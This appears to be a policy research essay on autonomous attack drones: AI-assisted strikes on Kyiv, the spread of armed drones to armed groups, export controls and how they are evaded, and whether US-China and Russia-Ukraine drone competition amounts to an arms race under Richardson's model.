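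At about 8.50 am on 3 December, a drone hit the roof of a shopping centre above a metro station in Kyiv's Obolon district and killed at least four people. The all-clear had just sounded, according to Zoria's *The alert was over* (2026). An early report, The Straits Times' *Russian strike on Kyiv shopping mall kills four* (2026), called the weapon a missile, but later reports, including ABC News' *4 killed, 23 injured in Russian drone attacks on Kyiv* (2026), identified it as a drone. Strikes continued into the afternoon, hitting an empty 25-storey building, the area around another shopping centre, and homes in Chabany, outside the city. Rannou's *At least 11 killed, 77 injured in Russian attacks across Ukraine* (2026) put the day's toll at five dead and 36 injured in Kyiv, and one dead and 16 injured in the surrounding region.

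Kyiv observed a day of mourning on 4 December. Russia had launched another 71 drones at Ukraine overnight, 51 of them jet-powered. That evening, a strike on homes in the Kyiv area killed at least one person. Fenbert's *'Children may be trapped beneath the rubble'* (2026) reported that the strike used ballistic missiles, so it is not evidence about drones.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president, blamed the scattered hits of 2 December on how the drones responded to jamming. He said Kyiv has two "domes" of electronic interference. One keeps drones from using satellite navigation, and the other disrupts drones that an operator steers by radio. A Shahed-type drone that loses its remote guidance normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel. On 2 December, he said, Russia used a different program, and the drones were attacking essentially "anywhere"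 using their own guidance systems.

According to Skuratov's summary, the Financial Times similarly reported that Russia is increasingly using drones with AI target detection against Kyiv to get around Ukrainian jamming. Analysts and Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that such a drone, once jammed, might attack any building in the city.

If this is right, software chose which building to hit in a city that people in Russia had selected. The drones would also be hard to classify under definitions of an autonomous weapon, since they might start selecting targets only after jamming had cut them off. Jamming would then protect the intended target partly by shifting the danger to people nearby. Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* that Beskrestnov said jamming can neither bring these drones down nor direct them to a particular area, and that the missiles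 that do work against them all come from abroad.

The casualties and the use of jet-powered drones are well documented. There is also good evidence that Russia has drones that can detect targets on their own, including the V2U drones that Ukraine has captured. But Beskrestnov only inferred from the pattern of hits that targeting software chose the shopping centre or the embassy. h.ua reported that rescuers called the strikes chaotic and recorded no hits on military sites.

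But a drone can also crash into an arbitrary building because it has lost its way or because air defences have damaged it. Falling debris probably caused the recent damage to the British ambassador's residence, for example. Russia may also have aimed at some of the buildings. Kyrylo Budanov, who runs the Ukrainian president's office, accused it of openly targeting the embassies of partner countries. Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, saw the more frequent strikes on central Kyiv as a sign that Russia had changed tactics and become more willing to take risks. Both explanations could be partly true if Russian planners sent the drones to the city centre and let the software choose targets there.

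Some analysts suspect that Russia is using Kyiv to test its software. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over Kyiv in 48 hours of daytime attacks. He argues that Russia is calibrating the drones' camera guidance and using civilians' videos to see what the drones hit. Testing would explain why Russia flies these drones by day, when they are less effective than at night. But Russia may instead want to frighten people and disrupt their work, or the drones' cameras may need daylight. These explanations could all be true, but a deliberate experiment has the least direct evidence.

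### How many attacks are autonomous

No reliable figure exists for the share of drone attacks that are autonomous. The closest is from 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it was making a year. That figure is two years old and measures purchases rather than attacks. It is also a poor measure of autonomous weapons, because CSIS found that drones with AI features at the time typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves.

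Later accounts disagree about how much drones can do without an operator. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, based on more than a dozen interviews, found no weapon that could navigate, detect, select and strike "all in one package". This seems to conflict with Ukrainian intelligence's description of the V2U. Kryzhanivska also writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

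Beskrestnov has made the strongest claim of widespread use. In July 2026 he said that Russian forces had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya strike drone "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). He had earlier described a Molniya that attacked with a camera and a computer but no control antenna, so soldiers who listen for a drone's radio signals would get no warning of it. But he gave no numbers for Zaporizhzhia, and in the earlier report he had said only that fully autonomous targeting might come in the near future. "Autonomous" may therefore refer mainly to how these drones navigate.

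Small Wars Journal (2026) described a reported Ukrainian test in which drones had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the government has not confirmed it. According to the journal, flying without a constant link to a person has become fairly common in Ukraine. Such flights could make up a large share of attacks even if few drones choose their own targets, in which case counting the two together would greatly overstate how often drones do so.

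A few working models are enough to show that a drone can attack without a pilot, even if such attacks are rare. Cheap drones can clearly attack a target that a person has marked. The evidence suggests that drones that find their own targets also work and are in limited use, but not that they can reliably tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. An army that cares about that difference has a reason to keep a person involved, while an army willing to hit anything in a city can use the current software.

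## Who can obtain autonomous drones, and whether supply can be controlled

The best evidence of drones that find their own targets comes from the war in Ukraine, where two large armies are developing them. The argument's second premise is that such drones will spread much further, to small states and armed groups. To use them in large numbers, a group needs airframes and parts, software that finds targets, and people who can build, arm and launch the drones. Someone has to carry the hardware across a border, but anyone can copy the software almost for free, and people can learn the skills from those who already have them.

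### Who already uses armed drones

Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED) records political violence around the world. Its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups, from insurgents to drug cartels, that attacked with drones at least once in five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. That year, such groups used drones in at least 17 countries, including Myanmar, Mexico, Colombia and Syria. One attack is enough for a group to be counted, so the total shows how many groups can get an armed drone but not how many can fight with them regularly.

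Counts of attacks vary with the method. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90% of non-state drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa, where Hamas and Yemen's Houthis are prominent users. That share is hard to reconcile with ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), which attributes more than 2,100 drone strike events since December 2021 to groups fighting Myanmar's military government. ACLED's figure understates the number of drones, because it treats all strikes on one place in one day as a single event and leaves out strikes made during battles. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, but the defence ministry counted 333 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The sources all show use rising quickly.

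Armed groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, went from failed drone bombings to coordinated attacks in less than three years. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, made its first recorded drone attack in September 2023, when a quadcopter dropped two homemade bombs on a rival militia and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had made 187 attacks, according to ACLED data obtained by Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) for *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*. JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in Mali, had made 235 between them. Lyammouri (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, counted 245 incidents by early July across a wider set of groups, and found that defenders had used counter-drone equipment in only ten of them.

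States are also producing and exporting armed drones at much higher rates than before, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that African governments have bought more of them every year since 2015. In Sudan's civil war, both sides depend on foreign suppliers. ACLED says that Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply the army, while networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply its enemy, the Rapid Support Forces. Drone attacks in Sudan killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

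Almost all of this evidence concerns drones with human pilots. On 11 March 2026, the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a camp at Gao airport in Mali. A Russian air-defence system shot down most of the first wave but failed against the second. Lyammouri notes that the attack does not meet NATO's definition of a swarm, which requires autonomy, although news reports called it one.

A few descriptions suggest more autonomy without establishing it. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a video from Mali in which a quadcopter "locks on" to a Russian vehicle and dives, which could mean terminal guidance or a pilot with good aim. ACLED writes that Myanmar's army has one-way attack drones that hover, identify targets and then strike, but this would also fit a loitering munition whose operator is watching its camera. The spread of piloted drones to armed groups is well documented, but it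 is still mostly a forecast that autonomous ones will follow. Whether that forecast is right depends on how hard it is to make a piloted drone autonomous.

### Parts

Small attack drones are made largely from consumer electronics. Myanmar's resistance groups started by attaching small explosives to drones made for photography and farming, and later assembled their own from commercial parts to fly farther and carry heavier bombs. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) attributes drones' rapid spread in Myanmar to widely available commercial parts, freely available knowledge and networks for sharing it. Experts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that groups in the Sahel bought ordinary commercial models, smuggled them into the desert and refitted them.

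Nuclear weapons are easier to restrict than drones because, as the 2015 open letter noted, their raw materials are hard to obtain. Chemical weapons are a closer comparison, because some of their ingredients have industrial uses. But inspectors can monitor a limited list of chemicals and the plants that handle them. Attack drones have no comparable ingredient to monitor, since farmers, photographers and power companies buy the same motors, batteries and cameras. Choussat therefore sees no clear point at which to intervene. He adds that drones have legitimate conventional military uses, so governments cannot treat them all as weapons of mass destruction.

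But many of the parts come from China. DRONELIFE (2026), a trade news site, reports that many American drone makers still depend on Chinese suppliers for motors, batteries, radios, sensors and cameras. If American companies have not managed to replace these suppliers, few armed groups could. China's government therefore has more power than any other government to make small drones scarce.

China has used some of its power over the drone market against the United States. In June 2026 it put ten American entities, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, on its export control list, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). In August it ordered a strict case-by-case review of listed drones and parts bound for the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.*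 (2026). Such restrictions give other countries a reason to build their own supply, which would weaken China's hold on the market over time.

### Software and chips

The software that lets a drone recognise a vehicle is closely related to the software in driverless cars and warehouse robots. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that much of it is open source, so anyone can download it, and that engineers who can adapt it are not scarce.

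They also argue that export controls on AI chips cannot keep AI out of drones. Their example is the V-Bat, a drone made by the American company Shield AI that can fly autonomously in a swarm. Its onboard computer performs about 100 trillion operations a second. The United States restricted chips that perform 4,800 trillion or more, because it was targeting the chips used in large data centres. A threshold low enough to cover the V-Bat's chip would also cover the chips in many civilian robots. Such a limit might not work for long either, since the chip uses a manufacturing process from 2018 and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, already advertises a comparable one.

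Simmons-Edler and colleagues think good military data will be harder to get. Free software may recognise people and cars, but developers need many labelled pictures of two armies' vehicles to train software to tell them apart. The researchers suggest that governments protect these datasets and the models trained on them, which they consider more feasible than restricting AI research.

This protection has two weaknesses. First, every drone that finds its own targets carries a trained model, which an enemy may be able to extract if the drone crashes without burning. Some do, including the V2Us that Ukraine captured. Encryption could make extraction harder, but an army that launches thousands of drones gives its enemies many chances to try. Second, the shortage of military data does least to hinder people who want to attack civilians at random, because they only need a model that recognises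 people.

### Skill

Buying a drone is easier than learning to fight with it. An FLA spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians trained the group's fighters outside Mali in a 30-day course in 2023. The group launched its first one-way attack drones about ten months later. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies that the country supports illegal armed groups in the Sahel. United Nations experts reported that the Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach its West African affiliates about drones. According to ADF Magazine, which covers African security, al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's Somali branch are both working with the Houthis to develop drones.

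Once the knowledge reaches a region, it seems to spread quickly. Lyammouri classed about 71% of the operators in Sahel attacks in 2024 as basic, but only 43% of those in 2025. He also found that the delay between one group adopting a technique and another doing so had shrunk to as little as two months.

Software that steers and finds targets could replace some of this skill. A group can fly only as many piloted drones at once as it has pilots, whereas a few people could launch a large number of autonomous ones. But piloting is only part of the work. In November 2024, resistance groups in Myanmar attacked an airbase and an army base at Meiktila with 24 drones, after nearly a year of planning. They lost a dozen drones across the trials and the attack. Even with autonomous drones, they would have had to find the money, make the explosives, get the drones within range and test everything. Autonomy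 would therefore remove one important limit on how many drones a group can use, but other limits would remain.

### What export controls cover

American and Chinese export rules mainly restrict drones that can fly far or for a long time. Until 2026, American exporters needed a licence to send most commercial drones to most countries. In January the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed this rule for drones that fly for less than an hour, citing their "broad foreign availability" in *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026). The bureau expected only about 30 fewer licence applications a year, which suggests that the old rule had affected little of the world's trade in small drones.

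In August the department raised the limit on flight endurance to three hours, according to the law firm Steptoe. Companies can now export drones below that limit, with a range under 300 kilometres, to most countries without a licence. Stricter rules still apply to military buyers in some countries and to drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors. The department kept the rule on sensors so that adversaries could not buy a cheap drone just to remove its camera.

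China's latest export rules, which took effect on 18 November 2026, also use a three-hour threshold. Drones that can fly longer than that need a licence, according to Chen (2026) in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*. For drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and cope with strong gusts, exporters only have to file details before each shipment.

An FPV drone carrying explosives usually flies for about 15 minutes, according to Choussat, so neither threshold covers it. International controls have the same gap. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states, applies its tightest limits to aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. SIPRI finds that such agreements cover only parts of the problem and that no binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones.

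China's rules on parts are more relevant to small autonomous drones. They cover autopilots designed for drones, and radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten of the restricted aircraft. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, says they also cover software for autonomous navigation and swarm control. But they restrict brushless motors only if they are rated at three kilowatts or more, which is far more powerful than those in a camera quadcopter. In August, before the new rules, *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything* (chinatechbite, 2026) noted that ordinary batteries, low-power motors and standard cameras were usually outside the list too.

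Since 2024, China has also barred its exporters from selling any drone, listed or not, if they know or should know that the buyer will use it for military purposes or terrorism. As written, the rule closes much of the gap, but its effect depends on how much exporters find out about their customers and whether the government punishes those who don't ask.

### How buyers get around the rules

Russia has kept making drones in very large numbers under Western sanctions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that its Lancet munition tracked targets with a computing module from the American company Nvidia. Choussat concludes from the chip sanctions that ordinary consumer supply chains contain too many of the necessary components for anyone to cut off the supply.

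Russia now gets nearly 90% of the critical components and technologies covered by sanctions through China, up from 80% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). The figure covers more than drone parts, but it is a bad sign for China's 2024 rule against military sales. American officials had already said in April 2024 that Chinese sales to Russia for use against Ukraine were surging (Fortune, 2024).

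The rules of November 2026 may do more, because they cover some of the engines in the Shahed-type drones that Russia assembles in Tatarstan. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China for the rules and said that Ukraine had given it details of the parts and their Chinese manufacturers. He also said that the rules still did not cover some critical components. It is too early to tell how strictly China will enforce the rules.

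Myanmar's army has evaded European controls in a similar way. Conflict Armament Research's *European components used to harden Myanmar weaponised drones* (2025) traced European anti-jamming modules to the army's drones, despite European Union sanctions. A company on the China-Myanmar border had signed a promise that nobody would use the modules for military purposes, so a seller who checked the paperwork would have found it in order. The company diverted the modules within weeks of receiving them.

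### Where cutting supply worked

The clearest case of a supply cut that hurt drone users also comes from Myanmar, but this one hurt the army's opponents. In September 2024 the military government asked China to stop drone parts and other dual-use goods from reaching resistance groups. China closed some border crossings, and the army reportedly ordered the arrest of people who sold or imported such goods in Myanmar. A farm drone that cost $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 by 2025, according to an expert interviewed by ACLED. The groups' drone strikes declined from late 2024.

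The supply cut was one of several causes. The army had also installed better jammers at most of its major bases, and one small group gave up on drones after losing seven of them to jamming. Inflation and a weaker currency also pushed up prices. ACLED does not separate these effects, so the case shows that restrictions can contribute to a decline, but not how much they achieve by themselves.

It also shows that when one country controls the supply, restrictions can favor one side of a war. They left the resistance short of drones, while the army received training support from China and Russia, and the army's leader had reportedly ordered thousands of drone parts from Chinese manufacturers. The restrictions also did not make civilians safer from the army. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 570 drone strikes by the army, which killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians.

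### Russell's proposal

In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2015 open letter, proposes controls to keep people from acquiring autonomous weapons in very large numbers. He wants governments and manufacturers to restrict the physical drones and make it hard to convert civilian ones in bulk. He accepts that nobody can stop the spread of targeting code once someone has adapted it for killing. He also sees no obvious way to stop people from building a few autonomous weapons at home, which he thinks would not be very different from the piloted drones that armed groups already have.

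Under one proposal, manufacturers of civilian drones would check who their customers are, program the drones to stay out of forbidden areas (geofencing), and build in hardware switches that can disable them. Intelligence agencies would look for people who stockpile parts or set up assembly lines. Designers of remotely piloted weapons would leave out any connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that a software update could not make the weapon autonomous. The proposal's precedents are American limits on how much uranium a person may possess and the international inspections that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons.

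Customer checks would stop careless buyers, but a middleman can defeat them, as happened with the diverted European modules. Geofencing and kill switches work only if the manufacturer's electronics stay in the drone. Groups that assemble drones from parts, such as Myanmar's resistance groups, can leave those electronics out.

Separating the processor from the firing circuit would help with drones that shoot or drop bombs, but it would do little about drones that crash into their targets, because a simple contact fuse can set off the explosive without a signal from the processor. Armies also have a strong reason to refuse this restriction, since they want to add guidance software to drones they already own to counter jamming.

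Watching for bulk purchases is the most promising part of the plan. A group would need roughly 10,000 motors to launch 2,500 quadcopters, and an order that large from a company with no customers would stand out in a peaceful country. It might not stand out in a war zone, where armies and volunteers buy parts in huge numbers every week. Watching purchases also wouldn't stop governments from supplying armed groups themselves. Russell recognises this problem and argues that controls on converted civilian drones are pointless if manufacturers can sell finished autonomous weapons to the same groups, which is one reason he also wants a treaty.

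### Whether restrictions are futile

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call restrictions on AI hardware and software "futile". They expect autonomous weapons to become available worldwide whatever governments do, and fear that trying to prevent this would lead to censorship of research and visa bans on scientists. Their case is strong for software and small chips but weaker for complete drones, motors and batteries, because someone has to make, ship and pay for each one.

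Whether a restriction succeeds also depends on its aim. Evidence from Russia and Myanmar suggests that restrictions will not keep every armed group from ever having an autonomous drone. Lyammouri's modelling offers some support for the more modest aim of making large attacks rarer or delaying them until defences improve. He judges that armed groups in the Sahel are probably limited by how many drones they have rather than by what they can do with them. JNIM prefers to drop bombs from drones that can return, which preserves its stock. If prices doubled, a group in this position would carry out fewer attacks. The effect would be smaller for FPV drones that cost only a few hundred dollars, because they would still be cheap at twice the price.

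Restrictions that raise the price of drones could also have the unwelcome side effect of giving buyers more reason to invest in guidance. In the earlier example, a $500 guidance module had to double the hit rate of a $500 drone to pay for itself. If the drone's price rose to $1,000, the same module would have to raise the hit rate by only 50%. Restrictions that raised the price of modules by as much would avoid this effect. China's decision to restrict autopilots along with engines and motors therefore makes sense, although its smaller manufacturers may find ways around the restrictions.

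## Whether the competition in drones is an arms race

The argument's third premise is that competition pushes states towards more autonomy. The signatories of the 2015 open letter expected a global arms race, and many people now say that one has begun. But governments can buy huge numbers of drones for other reasons. An agreement could stop two rivals that arm only because of each other, but it would be much harder to reach if each wanted the drones anyway.

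### What counts as an arms race

In an arms race, each side builds up because the other does. A simple test is whether a government would buy fewer weapons if its rival stopped buying them. The political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1958 definition, which scholars still use, limited the term to peacetime. He also distinguished races in numbers from races in quality, in which each side tries to field a better type of weapon.

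Armies at war also react to each other, because they need to stop losing soldiers and vehicles to particular weapons. This adaptation can be as fast and expensive as any arms race. But a lasting peace removes most of the pressure to adapt, whereas a peacetime arms race can continue for decades without any fighting.

In ordinary modernisation, an army replaces outdated equipment and would do so even if other armies stood still. In a competition to adopt a technology, every side can get the technology, and the advantage goes to the army that first learns to organise, train and fight with it. Extra money may do little to speed up that learning.

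### Richardson's model

The best-known mathematical account of arms races comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. He described two rivals' arms, x and y, with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the growth rates of the two arsenals. The terms ky and lx represent fear, which makes a government add arms faster the more its rival has. The terms −ax and −by represent the burden of an arsenal, which slows growth as the arsenal gets larger. The constants g and h represent grievances and ambitions that would lead a government to arm even if its rival had no arms.

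Suppose the first side acquires one extra weapon. The second side eventually adds l/b weapons in response, and the first side then adds k/a for each of those, which comes to kl/ab weapons. If kl/ab is less than one, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and both arsenals settle. If it is greater than one, each round is larger than the last and the arsenals grow without limit.

For example, suppose a and b are 0.5, g and h are 1, and both sides start with no weapons. If the reaction terms k and l are both 0.4, growth stops when 0.4x − 0.5x + 1 = 0, at 10 weapons each. If they are both 0.6, each arsenal grows at a rate of 0.1x + 1, so it grows faster as it gets larger.

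| Reaction terms (k and l) | Arms after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 64 | 191 | No limit |

When neither side reacts to the other, each arms for its own reasons and stops at 2, which is roughly how ordinary modernisation would look. With reaction terms of 0.4, each side ends up with five times as many weapons, so even a competition that settles can add a lot. Small changes matter most near the threshold. With reaction terms of 0.49, each side would settle at 100, but with 0.51 they would never settle.

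One government's fear won't cause a runaway arms race if its rival barely reacts. With reaction terms of 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the two sides settle at levels of about 5.8 and 3.2.

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of Europe's two alliances before the First World War. It fitted very closely, but he used figures for only five years. He said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments do sometimes plan ahead, run short of money and sign treaties. The model also leaves out how good the weapons are and how many of them a war uses up.

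Rising drone totals don't prove that rivals are reacting to each other. If two armies learn that drones work, both will buy more, even if neither cares how many the other has.

### Measures and countermeasures in Ukraine

The FPV drones that the Russian and Ukrainian armies began using in late 2022 depended on radio. During 2023 both armies spread jammers along the front, which raised the cost of each hit and made it worth paying for other ways to guide drones. Russia began using drones that trail an optical fibre in the spring of 2024, and Ukrainian manufacturers were making their own by the end of the year. Both armies put up physical defences against the fibre-optic drones, such as nets over supply roads.

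Engineers developed onboard guidance over the same period. Ukraine began buying drones with AI features in 2024 and reported on Russia's V2U drone in 2025. Jamming would make fibre-optic control and onboard guidance useful even if the enemy had no drones, so this part of the sequence is mostly wartime adaptation.

The contest over long-range drones is more reciprocal. Russia began importing Shahed drones from Iran in 2022 and later built its own in Tatarstan. Kyle Glen, a researcher who monitors the campaign, says Russia's monthly launches rose from around 400 before the escalation that began in summer 2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026 (cited in Rushton, 2026, *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*).

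Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, which attack other drones in flight. A typical one, the Sting, costs around $2,300. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian crews showed in 2025 that interceptors worked in combat, but began using them at scale only in 2026. The crews flew nearly 55% more interceptor missions in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Rushton reports that Ukraine's interception rate against the older, propeller-driven Shaheds peaked at around 95%.

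Russia then switched to jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym and colleagues. By 26 September it had launched more than 2,730 that month, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky, and Ukraine was intercepting only about 55% of them. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that the jet-powered drones threaten the cheap interceptors that keep air defence affordable, but do not defeat Ukraine's missile defences.

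The switch to jets shows how misleading a count of weapons can be. If Ukraine had stopped 95% of the drones that Russia launched in May, about 375 would have got through. At an interception rate of 55%, about 1,230 of September's jets got through. Russia would have got more than three times as many drones through with little more than a third as many launches.

Ukraine's interceptors explain why Russia decided to make so many jet-powered drones better than they explain why it developed them. Ukrainian intelligence had photographed a jet-powered Geran-3 by September 2025, months before interceptors were working at scale, so Russia must have begun developing it earlier. On 4 June 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that Russia planned to raise the jets' share of its strike drones to 50%. Russian planners had evidently decided this before or soon after the interceptors'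 best month, and may have been anticipating Ukraine's defences as well as reacting to them.

Ukrainian manufacturers are building interceptors with their own jet engines and training AI to help guide the chase. They expect to need up to six months to build enough interceptors and train the pilots, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026). Russia is building a next generation of drones that fly at 800 kilometres an hour, and Ukraine says it is already working on ways to stop them, according to Mukhina's *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (2026).

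This sequence meets the basic test for an arms race in quality, because Ukraine would not be paying for interceptors that can catch jets if it did not face the jets. The only requirement it does not meet is Huntington's, that an arms race take place in peacetime.

### How many drones Russia and Ukraine make

Most of the figures for both countries come from Ukraine. Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In November, the European Union's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, relayed a Ukrainian estimate that Russia will use about 10 million drones in 2026 and perhaps 20 million in 2027, according to the Ukrainian news report *Росія може застосувати проти України 20 мільйонів дронів у 2027 році* (24 Канал, 2026).

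The French analyst Clément Molin compared official statements and found that Ukraine launched an average of 237 long-range drones a day in April, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The table also includes Glen's count for May and the Institute for the Study of War's estimates for 2025.

| | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drones made in 2025 | Close to 3 million | Around 2 million |
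| All drones in 2026 | 10 million made a year | About 10 million used |
| What comes next | Target of 20 million a year | Perhaps 20 million used in 2027 |
| Long-range drones launched per day, spring 2026 | 237 | About 240 |

The two columns are very similar, but the rows count different things. The 2025 figures cover only FPV drones, so they do not show that Ukraine's total output has more than tripled. The best like-for-like comparison is for Russia, which planned to make about 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Syrskyi. Ukraine also has a reason to give high numbers for both sides, because it is asking allies for money. In June its government said it could make more than 30 million drones and robots a year with enough allied funding (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*).

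Even if the totals are too high, officials openly say that they are matching the enemy. Kubilius said that Ukraine, with European help, could match Russia's 20 million drones, according to Укрінформ's *Наступного року РФ може використати проти України близько 20 мільйонів дронів*. The EU is preparing to release €14.4 billion of its loan to Ukraine to pay for drones and ammunition in 2027. A Russian state news site reported the same remarks as a European plan to supply Ukraine with up to 20 million drones (Мулько, 2026, *Евросоюз планирует поставить Украине до 20 млн дронов в 2027 году*). A Russian reader could easily conclude that Russia needed to catch up.

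Zelensky made a similar argument in September. He said that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027, and promised that "There will be a response" (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). He attributed the figure to internal Russian documents that Ukrainian intelligence had obtained. This is one side's claim about the other's plans, and he made it while asking allies for tougher sanctions and more help against drones.

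Some of the growth has other causes. To put pressure on Russia's economy, Zelensky wants to raise Ukraine's long-range drones from about 300 a day to 1,000. The drones have already cut Russia's fuel production, and Ukraine would want to hit refineries even if Russia had no drones. Ukraine is continuing this campaign although the United States has asked it to concentrate on the front line and medium-range strikes, according to *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes* (Livingstone, 2026).

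Drones are also replacing other weapons. They made up 31% of Ukraine's weapons needs in early 2026, and Kubilius expects 62% in 2027. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones account for 95% of strikes on the battlefield (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). An army that buys drones instead of shells can double its drones without doubling its firepower, so drone totals alone overstate how fast the two countries are arming.

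### The United States and China

The American programme began as an explicit reaction to China. In August 2023 the Defense Department announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within two years, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the deadline the department had fielded hundreds. It then moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It also began Drone Dominance, a separate programme of about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones.

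The sums under discussion in 2026 are much larger. In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Congress for $50 billion to expand autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). In June the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had said that it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if Congress refused a wider $350 billion package, according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026).

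China does not publish what it spends on military drones or how many it makes. It displayed several uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, so it is developing them, but the parade did not show how many it will buy. China's civilian industry may be a more important advantage. Many American drone makers already depend on it for parts, and China could probably use it to expand military production quickly in a crisis. American planners therefore have to consider what China could build as well as what it has, but Richardson's equations do not account for unused production capacity.

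There is much better evidence that the United States is reacting to China than that China is reacting to the United States. China may be building drones because of American ones, because it has watched the war in Ukraine, or because it wants them for a possible war over Taiwan. If China barely reacts to American purchases, Richardson's model predicts that the competition will level off even if the United States reacts strongly.

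### Scharre's objection

Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, rejects the term "arms race" for the contest between the United States and China. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he pointed out that AI accounted for only about 1% of the US defence budget. One would expect a country in an arms race to spend far more. He calls the contest an "adoption competition", won by the side whose organisation makes the best use of a technology that both can get. Armies faced a similar problem with the tank and the aeroplane, when working out how to use them mattered more than owning the best model.

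Complaints by American politicians support him. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the slow purchase of new technology and the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields". It adds that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not solve such problems. Replicator's missed deadline also suggests that the department has struggled to supply its troops with the drones it announced.

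Scharre's argument is weak in relying on budget share, because countries can race to build cheap weapons on small budgets. The Senate committee recommended about $1.07 trillion for defence in 2027. One per cent of that is $10.7 billion, which would buy more than 4.6 million interceptors at the Sting's price. Scharre himself notes that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

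The direction of spending is better evidence of why the two sides are competing than a budget share, which shows only how expensive the competition is. Hegseth's $50 billion would equal nearly 5% of the committee's total, though "autonomous and robotic systems" is a broader category than AI, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Michael's willingness to give up conventional weapons also suggests that drones matter more to the department than their budget share implies.

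Scharre is still right that spending is a poor measure of military strength. A contest over adoption can also be an arms race. If one army learned to use drones well and its rival bought more drones out of fear, the first army's adoption would have started an arms race.

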